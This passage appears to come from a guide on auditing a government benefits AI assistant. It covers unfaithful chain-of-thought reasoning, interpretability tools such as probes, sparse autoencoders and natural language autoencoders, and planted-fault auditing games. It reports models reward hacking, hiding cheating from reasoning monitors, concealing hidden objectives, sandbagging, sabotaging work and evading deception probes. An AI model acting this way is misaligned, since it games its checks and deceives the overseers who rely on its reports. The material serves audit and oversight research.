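5. Have someone mark whether the reasoning in each changed pair cites nationality as a factor. Repeating the enquirer's nationality at the start doesn't count.

If she has to write the enquiries herself, she could follow the example of *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), which based its questions about 50 American government benefits on the eligibility rules on an official website. ChatGPT drafted the scenarios, and the researchers checked them.

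Using the real service matters because the contractor's instructions can affect the result. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) found that incidental details swayed models' choices and ratings without appearing in their reasoning. In one setting, a monitor that read the reasoning detected the influence in 16% of cases. When the researchers told the models to focus on the relevant facts, the monitor's detection rate fell to 5%, although the details still influenced the choices. A contractor might add such an instruction to make the assistant fairer.

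Suppose, using invented numbers, that the advice changes in 40 of the 1,000 pairs and the written reasoning mentions nationality in 6 of those 40. In the other 34, or 85%, the reasoning doesn't mention it. Because there are only 40 changes, the 95% confidence interval for that percentage is wide, from about 70% to 94%.

The 40 changes don't prove that nationality matters, because the software's random choice of tokens can change an answer by itself. The auditor has to check which group received the worse advice in each pair. If it was foreign nationals in 31 pairs and citizens in 9, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance in only about one in 1,500 audits. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used. If the split were 21 to 19, she would have no evidence of bias in either direction. The 85% would then mean little, because a factor that had no effect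 doesn't need to appear in the reasoning.

With the 31 to 9 split, foreign nationals do worse in a net 22 pairs per thousand. If they send 20,000 enquiries a month like the ones she tested, a net total of about 440 enquiries will get worse advice than if citizens had sent them.

She can conclude that nationality affects the advice and that the written reasoning usually omits it, so the agency can't defend itself by pointing out that its logs never mention nationality. She can't conclude that the model conceals nationality on purpose, or that 85% of all its reasoning is unfaithful, because she tested one factor and examined only the pairs in which the advice changed. The 960 unchanged pairs don't show that nationality had no effect, because in some of them it might have raised the chance of a "no" from 60% to 70% without changing the answers she sampled.

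Comparing the two texts in a changed pair can still help her find the cause. If the assistant keeps using the old income for foreign nationals and the new one for citizens, the contractor has something specific to fix.

Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest factors to test from a sample of the files, so that they weren't limited to factors somebody had already thought of. They found effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing that earlier manual studies had not covered. Testing more factors requires a stricter threshold, because some will look significant by chance. For twenty factors, a standard correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by twenty, giving 0.0025. The invented result, at about 0.0007, would still pass.

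### Why the agency should keep the text

In six of the changed pairs, the reasoning did mention nationality, which an official reading the logs could have noticed without a paired test. A mention is good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that nationality played no part. The reasoning can also reveal ordinary mistakes. If someone's eligibility depends on averaging six months of irregular wages, the assistant may need to write out the calculation, which an official can then check.

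Written reasoning has also exposed misconduct that looked deliberate in other systems. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a March 2025 study in which OpenAI had one model read another's reasoning during training. The monitored model sometimes wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on a programming task, and in one case it replaced a function it was supposed to write with a line that always reported success. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI says monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, who led an outside investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, said the investigation would have been much harder without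 transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

A benefits assistant that answers one question at a time offers fewer opportunities for such discoveries than an agent that works for hours. Storing the assistant's reasoning still costs little, and the auditor can't recover it if the agency deletes it. The logs will contain personal details, so the agency needs a lawful retention period and controls on who can read them.

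### How monitorability can be lost

In July 2025, around forty researchers called monitorability a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety (TNW, 2026). OpenAI was still fairly optimistic in March 2026, when it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By September, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, and that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning. Monitorability fell further in some tests of the next version, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

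In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the trend to continue as models become more capable. Better base models and some architecture changes let a model do more without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give it more control over what it writes. OpenAI acknowledges that measures of these two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability. Still, national developers use both kinds of training, often on much smaller models, so they should measure monitorability before and after each stage.

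They can also destroy it by trying to fix something else. In the study from March 2025, OpenAI penalised the model for writing about cheating, and the model learned to cheat without writing about it. If the benefits contractor saw the six answers that mention nationality and trained the assistant never to mention it, the logs would look cleaner, but the foreign nationals might still receive worse advice, and the auditor would have lost her easiest evidence. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that a developer can cause similar damage by accidentally including the reasoning in the material it grades during training.

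Plausible reasoning can also mislead its reader. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a monitoring model missed 19% of violations when it saw only a record of the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The published account doesn't give the number of records or explain the increase, and the monitor and the monitored model came from the same company, so they may have shared blind spots. An auditor can guard against being misled with little effort by having officials grade each answer before they read the reasoning behind it.

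Further training may reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. This improved monitorability in three models after other training had made their reasoning less monitorable. A government with the weights could try this on its own model. The auditor would need to repeat the paired test afterwards, because reasoning such as "Income too high, so the answer is no" is fully informative about the output but still omits the permit.

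She can also ask the base model's developer for its own measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish indicators for five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. But those indicators would cover only the base model.

### Officials also rationalise

Officials can also give reasons that didn't drive their decisions. A caseworker who distrusts foreigners may write that a payslip was unclear, and may even believe it. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), researchers asked GPT-3.5 about choosing between immigration applicants. It answered that gender should not matter, but its choices slightly favored women, as human decisions had. If courts accept such reasons from officials, an agency might ask why the assistant's reasons should have to meet a higher standard.

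Courts, however, treat an official's reasons mainly as a justification they can test, and do not assume the reasons are a complete account of the official's thinking. They ask whether the stated facts are true and whether the law allows a decision on those grounds. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court said that judges should normally assess an agency's decision on the explanation it gave at the time and the record behind it. The Court still rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the record showed that the explanation was contrived.

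This arrangement depends on things the assistant lacks. An official has a duty to decide honestly and can face questions or discipline for failing to do so. The decision usually leaves other evidence, such as notes and conversations with colleagues. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that child welfare caseworkers reach decisions through repeated discussion and procedure that language models don't replicate on their own. The assistant's paragraph doesn't bind anyone, and running the same enquiry again may produce a different one.

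The comparison holds better if an official checks the facts, applies the law and signs the reasons as their own. A court can then treat those reasons like any other official's, whatever the model computed. But the official's signature wouldn't remove the bias in the 1,000 pairs. Each refusal letter might give a lawful ground even though citizens with the same facts received the benefit of the doubt.

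The auditor has an advantage over a court here, because she can give the assistant the same enquiry a thousand times with one fact changed, and it keeps no memory of earlier runs. An official who received the same file twice with only the nationality changed would probably notice.

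## Inspecting the model's internal activations

The paired test showed that the benefits assistant gives foreign nationals worse advice and usually leaves nationality out of its written reasoning. To find out what happens between the enquiry and the answer, the auditor can record the model's activations, but she then needs a way to interpret them.

Some methods only describe what the activations contain, while others change the activations to find out what they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as the main distinction between methods, because only those that change the activations can support a claim about causes.

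### Probes

To build a probe that reads from the activations whether an enquirer has a temporary residence permit, the auditor would:

1. Collect several hundred enquiries from temporary and permanent residents and label each one.
2. Run them through the model and save the activations $h$ at one layer, at the last token before the answer.
3. Fit a list of weights $w$ and a number $b$ so that the score below is close to 1 for temporary residents and close to 0 for everyone else.
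4. Measure how well the score separates enquiries that she left out of the fitting.

$$s(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

For Gnani-Evon, $w$ would contain 2,688 numbers. Fitting so few numbers takes very little computing, and scoring an answer adds almost nothing to the computing needed to produce it, so the agency could run a probe on all 200,000 enquiries a month.

Probes can detect internal states that never appear in the output. Seth and Sankarapu describe a study of reasoning models in which a probe measured the models' internal tendency to refuse a request. The readings fell sharply partway through the reasoning, before the models began to answer.

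However, a deception probe can respond to the style of its training examples, much as a probe for testing can respond to formatting. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes trained in the standard way on Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, were fragile. Training on examples in varied styles restored nearly perfect detection, with average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles the probes had not been trained on. A probe for the benefits assistant should therefore be trained on examples in the national language and in the styles claimants use.

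Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes sometimes flagged honest answers even in simple scenarios. A single general-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. They advise organisations to decide which type of deception they are worried about and build a probe for it.

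### Why most of a deception probe's flags would be wrong

Some deception probes have excellent test results. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study in which probes separated honest from strategically deceptive answers with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probes detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The tests used realistic scenarios in which the model concealed something, and the researchers had the model's weights and activations, as well as separate datasets for checking the probes.

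Suppose the benefits assistant answers a million enquiries, which takes five months, and 100 of its answers are deceptive. A probe that detects 95% of deceptive answers flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest answers, or 9,999. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.94\%$$

An official who needs ten minutes per answer would spend about 1,680 hours checking the flags. Checking flagged answers is still much better than checking at random, since 10,094 randomly chosen answers would include only about one that was deceptive. But the agency couldn't treat any single flag as evidence that the assistant had deceived someone.

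Counting the flags wouldn't help either. An assistant that never deceived anyone would trigger about 10,000 flags in a million answers, give or take 100 by chance. The 100 deceptive answers raise the expected count by only 94, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.

For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. The auditor can lower it by raising the threshold, but the probe then misses more deception. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, includes a probe for falsified reports with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification at a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate. The researchers replayed records of Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations, which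 may have made detection harder. Even so, an auditor should ask for the detection rate at the threshold the agency will actually use, because detection can drop sharply at a stricter threshold even when the AUROC is high.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second probe had the same error rates but independent errors, both probes would flag about 90 answers correctly and 100 falsely. Two probes trained on similar examples would probably share many errors, so the auditor would do better to have an official check the flagged answers against the law.

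### Sparse autoencoders

To build a probe, the auditor has to know what she is looking for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns to break activations into simpler parts without labelled examples. In its basic form, it computes a list of feature strengths $f$ from an activation $h$, then uses them to rebuild the activation as $\hat h$:

$$f=\max(0,\;W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

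Training adjusts the matrices and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activation, and the second penalises using many features at once. The list $f$ is usually much longer than $h$, but nearly all its entries are zero for any one token. Ideally, each nonzero entry stands for one recognisable concept.

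The features have no names, so researchers have to interpret them. In the process that Barez and colleagues describe, a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a label, such as "Python code that reads files". Another model uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on new text, and researchers check the predictions against the feature's actual activity. This tests the label, but it doesn't show whether the audited model uses the feature. The features can also change when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start.

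Labelling and training take a lot of resources. Barez and colleagues say that a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, can take thousands of processor-hours to train for a nine-billion-parameter model, which is Amália's size. By comparison, Jupiter-N's entire domestic fine-tuning took 74 processor-hours.

SAEs do worse than simple probes on some practical tasks. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies with this result, including one on detecting deception with automatically labelled features and another in which SAEs did worse than random baselines. They connect these results to a "pragmatic turn" at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models.

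Defenders of SAEs can reply that the comparison favours probes, which learn from labelled examples of the property being tested. Barez and colleagues suggest that discovery methods may be more useful for finding failures nobody has thought of. They also describe PISCES, which uses SAE features to find a concept in the model's weights and remove it. PISCES reduced the model's accuracy on the chosen concept to near chance while preserving its general abilities.

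The auditor can label permit holders' enquiries easily, so she should use a probe for the permit fault. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) would be worth the effort only if she had strange behaviour to explain and no idea where to start.

### Activation patching and steering

The permit probe would very likely work, since the enquiry mentions the permit and the model has to process the words. Its success wouldn't show that the permit affects the answer. For that, the auditor can use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another:

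1. Run an enquiry that mentions a temporary permit, and record how strongly the model favours "no" over "yes".
2. Run a matching enquiry that mentions a permanent permit, and save the activations at every layer and token.
3. Run the first enquiry again, replacing the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones.
4. Record how far the answer moves towards that of the second enquiry.
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

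If $d$ is the difference between the model's scores for "no" and "yes", the share of the permit's effect that one replacement removes is

$$E=\frac{d_{\text{temporary}}-d_{\text{patched}}}{d_{\text{temporary}}-d_{\text{permanent}}}$$

A value near 1 means the replacement removes nearly all of the effect, and a value near 0 means it changes almost nothing. Together, the values show where in the model the residence status influences the answer. Testing every position in a 100-token enquiry at every layer of a 52-layer model takes 5,200 runs, which is practical for a few enquiries but not for a month's worth.

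The map may be incomplete, because the model can have several pathways to the same answer. Patching is also harder to interpret in mixture-of-experts models such as Jupiter-N, which send each token through only some of their weights. Barez and colleagues point out that replacing activations in one layer can change which weights the later layers use, so the auditor can't easily separate the direct effect of the replacement from the effect of using different weights.

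Steering shifts the model's activations in a chosen direction. The auditor averages the difference between activations for temporary and permanent residents, then subtracts a multiple of that difference from the activations while the model answers new enquiries from permit holders. If refusals fall, and subtracting a random vector of the same length does not have this effect, she has evidence that the model's refusals depend on this direction.

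The contractor might then suggest leaving the steering on as a repair. This would be risky, because a steering direction calculated from one set of examples often works less well on related tasks. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that reduces toxic language on a benchmark may fail on new slang or in other languages. The agency would get no error message if the steering stopped working.

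### Activation oracles

Patching requires a specific comparison, and each probe tests for only one thing. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. They tested one of these oracles on a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, which had to help the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the secret word and the model's goal.

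*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training. The oracle learns from activations paired with questions and known answers, from yes-or-no classification tasks, and from predicting the text before or after a series of activations. Training takes substantial work, but afterward each question takes about as much computation as an ordinary query to a language model.

Checking the answers is harder. An oracle may reconstruct the enquiry from the activations and then answer from that text, as any reader could. If it answered that the enquirer had a temporary permit, the auditor might have learned only that this was stated in the enquiry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple changes to a question's wording shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one about a request involving electronic locks, it produced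 a confident but false explanation about memorable brand names.

A question also gives the oracle a hint about what to say. If the auditor asks whether the model suspects the enquirer of fraud, a yes may be only a plausible guess. She should word the question in several ways, ask it about matched enquiries, and include questions whose answers she already knows.

### Natural language autoencoders

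To look for awareness of testing, Anthropic translated activations into text with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method it introduced in May 2026. An NLA describes an activation without being given a question. Its two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor then tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone.

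If $V$ is the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor and $z$ the description, training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim V(h)$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. They first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. When they skipped this stage in early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variance was still missing.

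For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 processors, or about 580 processor-hours. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token of a 300-token reply from the benefits assistant would take about 150,000 tokens.

The success most relevant to national models involves replies in the wrong language. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to the language of the reply well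 before the model used it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired an English translation of a prompt with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples. A national project that translates conversations to make training data, as Jupiter-N's developers did for Welsh, could make the same mistake. The auditor would need the training data to confirm such a mistake, and a foreign developer may not have published any.

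Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were causally connected to the output. They gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, but the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. The description captured something about the plan, but probably not all of it.

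### Invented details and what reconstruction proves

NLAs also produce false details. One description from the couplet experiment quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than specific names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens.

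The auditor can catch many such inventions by comparing the description with the enquiry. If the description mentions a Moroccan applicant, for example, she can see whether the enquiry names a country. But if it says that the model suspects the applicant of lying, she can't check that against the enquiry. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and looking for independent evidence. In one of its audits, Claude gave the answer to a sum as 491 although a deliberately faulty tool had returned 492. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate analysis of its features supported this.

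A good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from a similar system built by Chalnev. That system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

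The verbaliser and reconstructor might even develop a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports this in a synthetic experiment where the truth was known. The verbalisers wrote false statements that the reconstructors relied on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their own NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the scores only slightly. Their test can detect a code that depends on exact wording, but it could miss one made of false statements, because a good translation would preserve them.

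*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on tasks closer to an audit. Every measure improved during the first 100 training steps, but some then declined even though reconstruction kept getting better. A short final stage that rewarded true claims about the text made the descriptions more accurate. Using that reward throughout training made them vague.

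They found that, for almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was better at naming an essay writer's native language when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the essay itself. A model can therefore represent a person's first language without being able to report it reliably when asked. The auditor's paired test for the nationality fault changed only the stated nationality, so it would have missed any bias triggered by the way foreign nationals write. She should add pairs that state the same facts in a native and a non-native style.

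NLAs seem to be less useful for predicting what would change an answer. Bazzani and Mossing cite a comparison in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The auditor doesn't need to predict the effect of removing the permit, because she can delete it and run the enquiry again.

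### Using a released NLA on a domestic model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released NLAs for four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*). Each NLA reads a single layer. None of the four models is the base of Amália, Gnani-Evon or Jupiter-N, so auditors of those three couldn't start from a released NLA for the base.

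If the contractor had built the benefits assistant on one of the four models, the auditor might be able to reuse that model's NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model but say they did not study this carefully. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did, and found that an NLA can work on lightly fine-tuned versions without retraining. The reconstruction became noticeably worse only for Llama, the largest of the four.

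This is encouraging for a contractor who used a small LoRA correction. It gives much weaker support for reusing an NLA after a project like Amália's, which involved far more training. Most of the fine-tuned models that Blasi Núñez and colleagues examined had learned to conceal a single word, which is a much smaller change than learning a country's language and benefits law. Another limitation is that they measured reconstruction, and a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true.

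The auditor should therefore measure the variance explained on the domestic checkpoint, using real enquiries in the national language. She should also check the descriptions against enquiries whose contents she knows. If either result is much worse than for the base model, she needs to retrain the NLA before relying on it.

### Why a readable feature is not yet an explanation

Suppose the auditor finds a feature labelled "temporary residence" that is active whenever the assistant refuses a permit holder. This doesn't establish that the feature causes the refusals. She can use patching and steering to test whether it influences them, but the label may still be wrong.

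One reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has numbers in each activation by giving them overlapping directions. If an activation is a sum of features with strengths $a_j$ and directions $v_j$ of length 1, then measuring it along direction $v_i$ gives

$$v_i\cdot h=a_i+\sum_{j\neq i}a_j\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from all the other features. In Gnani-Evon's 2,688 dimensions, two random directions have an overlap of about 0.02, positive or negative. This is small, but many features can be active at once, and related ones probably overlap more. A high reading for "temporary residence" might come partly from features for students or short leases.

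Even a tested explanation usually covers only part of the computation. Barez and colleagues describe efforts to explain networks trained on group operations, a narrow mathematical task. One team proposed an algorithm, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete, and a third found both incomplete. An auditor can hardly expect a full account of a benefits assistant with billions of weights. An SAE is also a separate model, so it may rebuild the activations correctly without computing them the way the original does.

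The auditor also has no complete list of what to look for. She searched for residence status because an earlier test had made her suspicious. If the base model contained something harmful that nobody had imagined, she wouldn't have known which probe to build. Barez and colleagues give the example of a safety team that examines the 1,000 features most clearly related to malice, finds nothing, and concludes that the model is safe. But features with harmless labels could still contribute to deception. A model may also use concepts that have no natural description in human language, and no label or NLA description would express those properly.

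### The disagreement over what these methods can deliver

Researchers disagree about how much of this can be fixed. Barez and colleagues contrast a pragmatic approach, which judges methods by their performance on useful tasks, with an ambitious one, which aims for a complete causal account of the model. Pragmatists can argue that partial understanding is enough when combined with good behavioural safeguards, and that waiting for complete understanding would delay useful services. Supporters of the ambitious approach answer that a deceptive model could evade every method that does not fully explain how it works. The survey rates the ambitious approach as more robust to deception, but that approach's results so far come mainly from small, controlled experiments.

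The survey also says that the link between understanding models and making them safer is "largely untested". It lists the absence of a capability among the things that internal methods are most needed to verify. That passage wouldn't support a supplier's certificate of absence, because it doesn't show that the methods can verify this, and the survey warns elsewhere that current methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour.

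In an audit, these methods are safer for generating hypotheses than for certifying that something is absent. When an NLA's output suggested that Claude had mistaken a user for a Russian speaker, researchers could test this by changing the prompt and searching the training data, and would have lost only some time if it was wrong. But if an auditor certifies that the assistant has no hidden objective because her probes found none, there may be no later test to reveal a mistake.

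Barez and colleagues recommend stating exactly what an inspection covered. The auditor could write that she used a named SAE at one layer and found no feature for discouraging applicants among the 1,000 features most active on 3,000 enquiries. She shouldn't shorten this to "the model has no such feature."

She should also keep the details of her probes from anyone who is still training the model. Barez and colleagues warn that capable models may learn to represent information in ways that resist published methods. A contractor could accidentally cause something similar by repeatedly adjusting the assistant until the permit probe stopped flagging it. The model might still treat permit holders differently in a way the probe no longer detected.

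## How often audits find faults planted on purpose

If an auditor studies the benefits assistant's answers and activations for a month and finds no hidden objective, there may be none, or she may have missed it. Her record on earlier models doesn't help her tell which, because nobody knows for certain whether those models had hidden objectives.

A planted-fault test avoids this problem. One team trains a known hidden behaviour into a model, and a second team audits the model without being told what the behaviour is. Because the first team knows the answer, it can count how often the auditors succeed. If the test includes some fault-free models, it can also count false alarms. These two rates come closest to measuring how accurate audits are. A probe's AUROC measures only the probe's performance, while a planted-fault test also reflects how the auditor chooses what to try and interprets the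 results.

### One hidden objective and four blind teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The planted objective concerned reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the model on documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of earning high scores. The researchers also trained it never to reveal this aim.

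Four teams then investigated the model. After a period of open exploration, each team was shown one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others that shared it. Three teams succeeded, all by finding the small set of training documents about reward-model errors. They could then read the list or ask the model for it. The best team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. The researcher prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, looked through the active SAE features, and found one that was also active on the documents.

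The fourth team, which failed, was the only one without the training data. According to Seth and Sankarapu, it was also limited to a programming interface, so the test can't show which restriction mattered more. No team had the weights but not the training data, which is what a government usually gets with an open-weight base model.

Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data, using the same sentence as the query, found the documents just as well as the SAE. The SAE did better when the starting point was an omelette recipe containing chocolate. The search returned only other recipes, but the active features included some about reward-model errors, and switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, partly because a real fault may not come with a small set of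 documents that explains it.

The result also depended on how the researchers had trained the model to conceal its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a copy of the model from Llama 3.3 70B. The original model sometimes revealed its objective when researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation (1.2% of samples) or continue a third-person account of its own odd behaviour (11.4%). Both methods worked on the copy at first, but almost never after further training against disclosure. One SAE feature still became active when the copy exploited an error. No blind team examined the copy, so it is unknown whether this feature would have helped an auditor.

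### False alarms on fault-free models

Anthropic's teams audited only one model, which was faulty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed faulty and fault-free models, so that auditors could also lose by flagging a model that had no fault. Sandbagging means concealing an ability by performing badly on tests of it. For example, a government testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks would get a falsely reassuring result if the model sandbagged.

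One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that these models had the ability the tests measured. The other three had no faults, but two had harmless oddities, such as using too many double negatives or suddenly changing language.

In a practice round with simpler models, the auditors could only read transcripts and vary the prompts. They identified one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms.

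The final round was harder, although the auditors had 160 person-hours and could also use deception probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged one of the two sandbaggers, but the other was the only model they recommended for deployment. They also flagged all three fault-free models with more than 90% confidence. One of these was a copy of the small model they had been given as a trusted reference, with added layers that did nothing.

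The probes had pointed to that sandbagger, with raised readings on many tasks. But double negatives also raised the readings on a fault-free model, and the auditors couldn't separate the two effects. They didn't trust the probes enough to act on them and relied mostly on transcripts and prompts, so the round is a poor measure of how much white-box access can help.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They fine-tuned models on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much the test score rose. The sandbagger they had recommended improved sharply, and their confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. They also withdrew one false alarm. But they became less sure about the sandbagger they had caught earlier, so their final score was two out of five. They had run out of time to train that model on the task where it underperformed.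 Later analysis found that this training would have raised the model's score by about 35 points.

This kind of training recovered the hidden ability in both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved fault-free models too. One gained 10 points on a test of difficult science questions, and the auditors continued to wrongly suspect it. An agency could still use the training to find out the most a model can do, if it doesn't need to know whether the model was sandbagging.

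Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. The auditors probably also exaggerated their confidence, because to win they had to report at least 90% confidence for every sandbagger.

Auditors did much better when the faults were easier to see. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. The test also included two benign models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who reviewed its reports classified all five models correctly within two hours.

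Working alone, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it left the incriminating examples out of its overall summary, and averaging the scores hid them among many milder problems. An auditor who uses such an agent should read the conversations it scored as most worrying, regardless of its summary.

A perfect score on five models is also weak evidence that auditors will judge the next one correctly. If the true detection rate were only 37%, auditors would still catch all three saboteurs about 5% of the time, since $0.37^3\approx0.05$. Similarly, if the false-alarm rate were 78%, they would still clear both benign models about 5% of the time.

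### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, a test large enough to compare auditing methods. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only when a particular subject comes up. One of these, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, is close to what the minister fears from a foreign base model.

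Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers planted it in two ways and concealed it in two ways. They trained half the models on example conversations that displayed the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described it. To conceal the behaviour, they trained some models on discreet answers to probing questions. They trained the rest with a stricter method that also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

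The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target model using chat and, in most configurations, one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. A second model writes up to 100 varied openings, and the target model continues each one as plain text, outside the chat format. With this tool, the agent succeeded on models that learned their behaviour from documents in 86.6% of runs with the milder concealment and 82.6% with the stricter kind. Since the four groups of models are the same size, the overall average of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the models trained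 on conversations. The contractor fine-tuned the benefits assistant on the agency's past correspondence, so a fault it introduced would probably have more in common with those in the conversation-trained models.

The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and then given the stricter concealment. Success on them averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The 22.2% is not directly comparable with the 58.0%, which is one tool's success rate across all the models.

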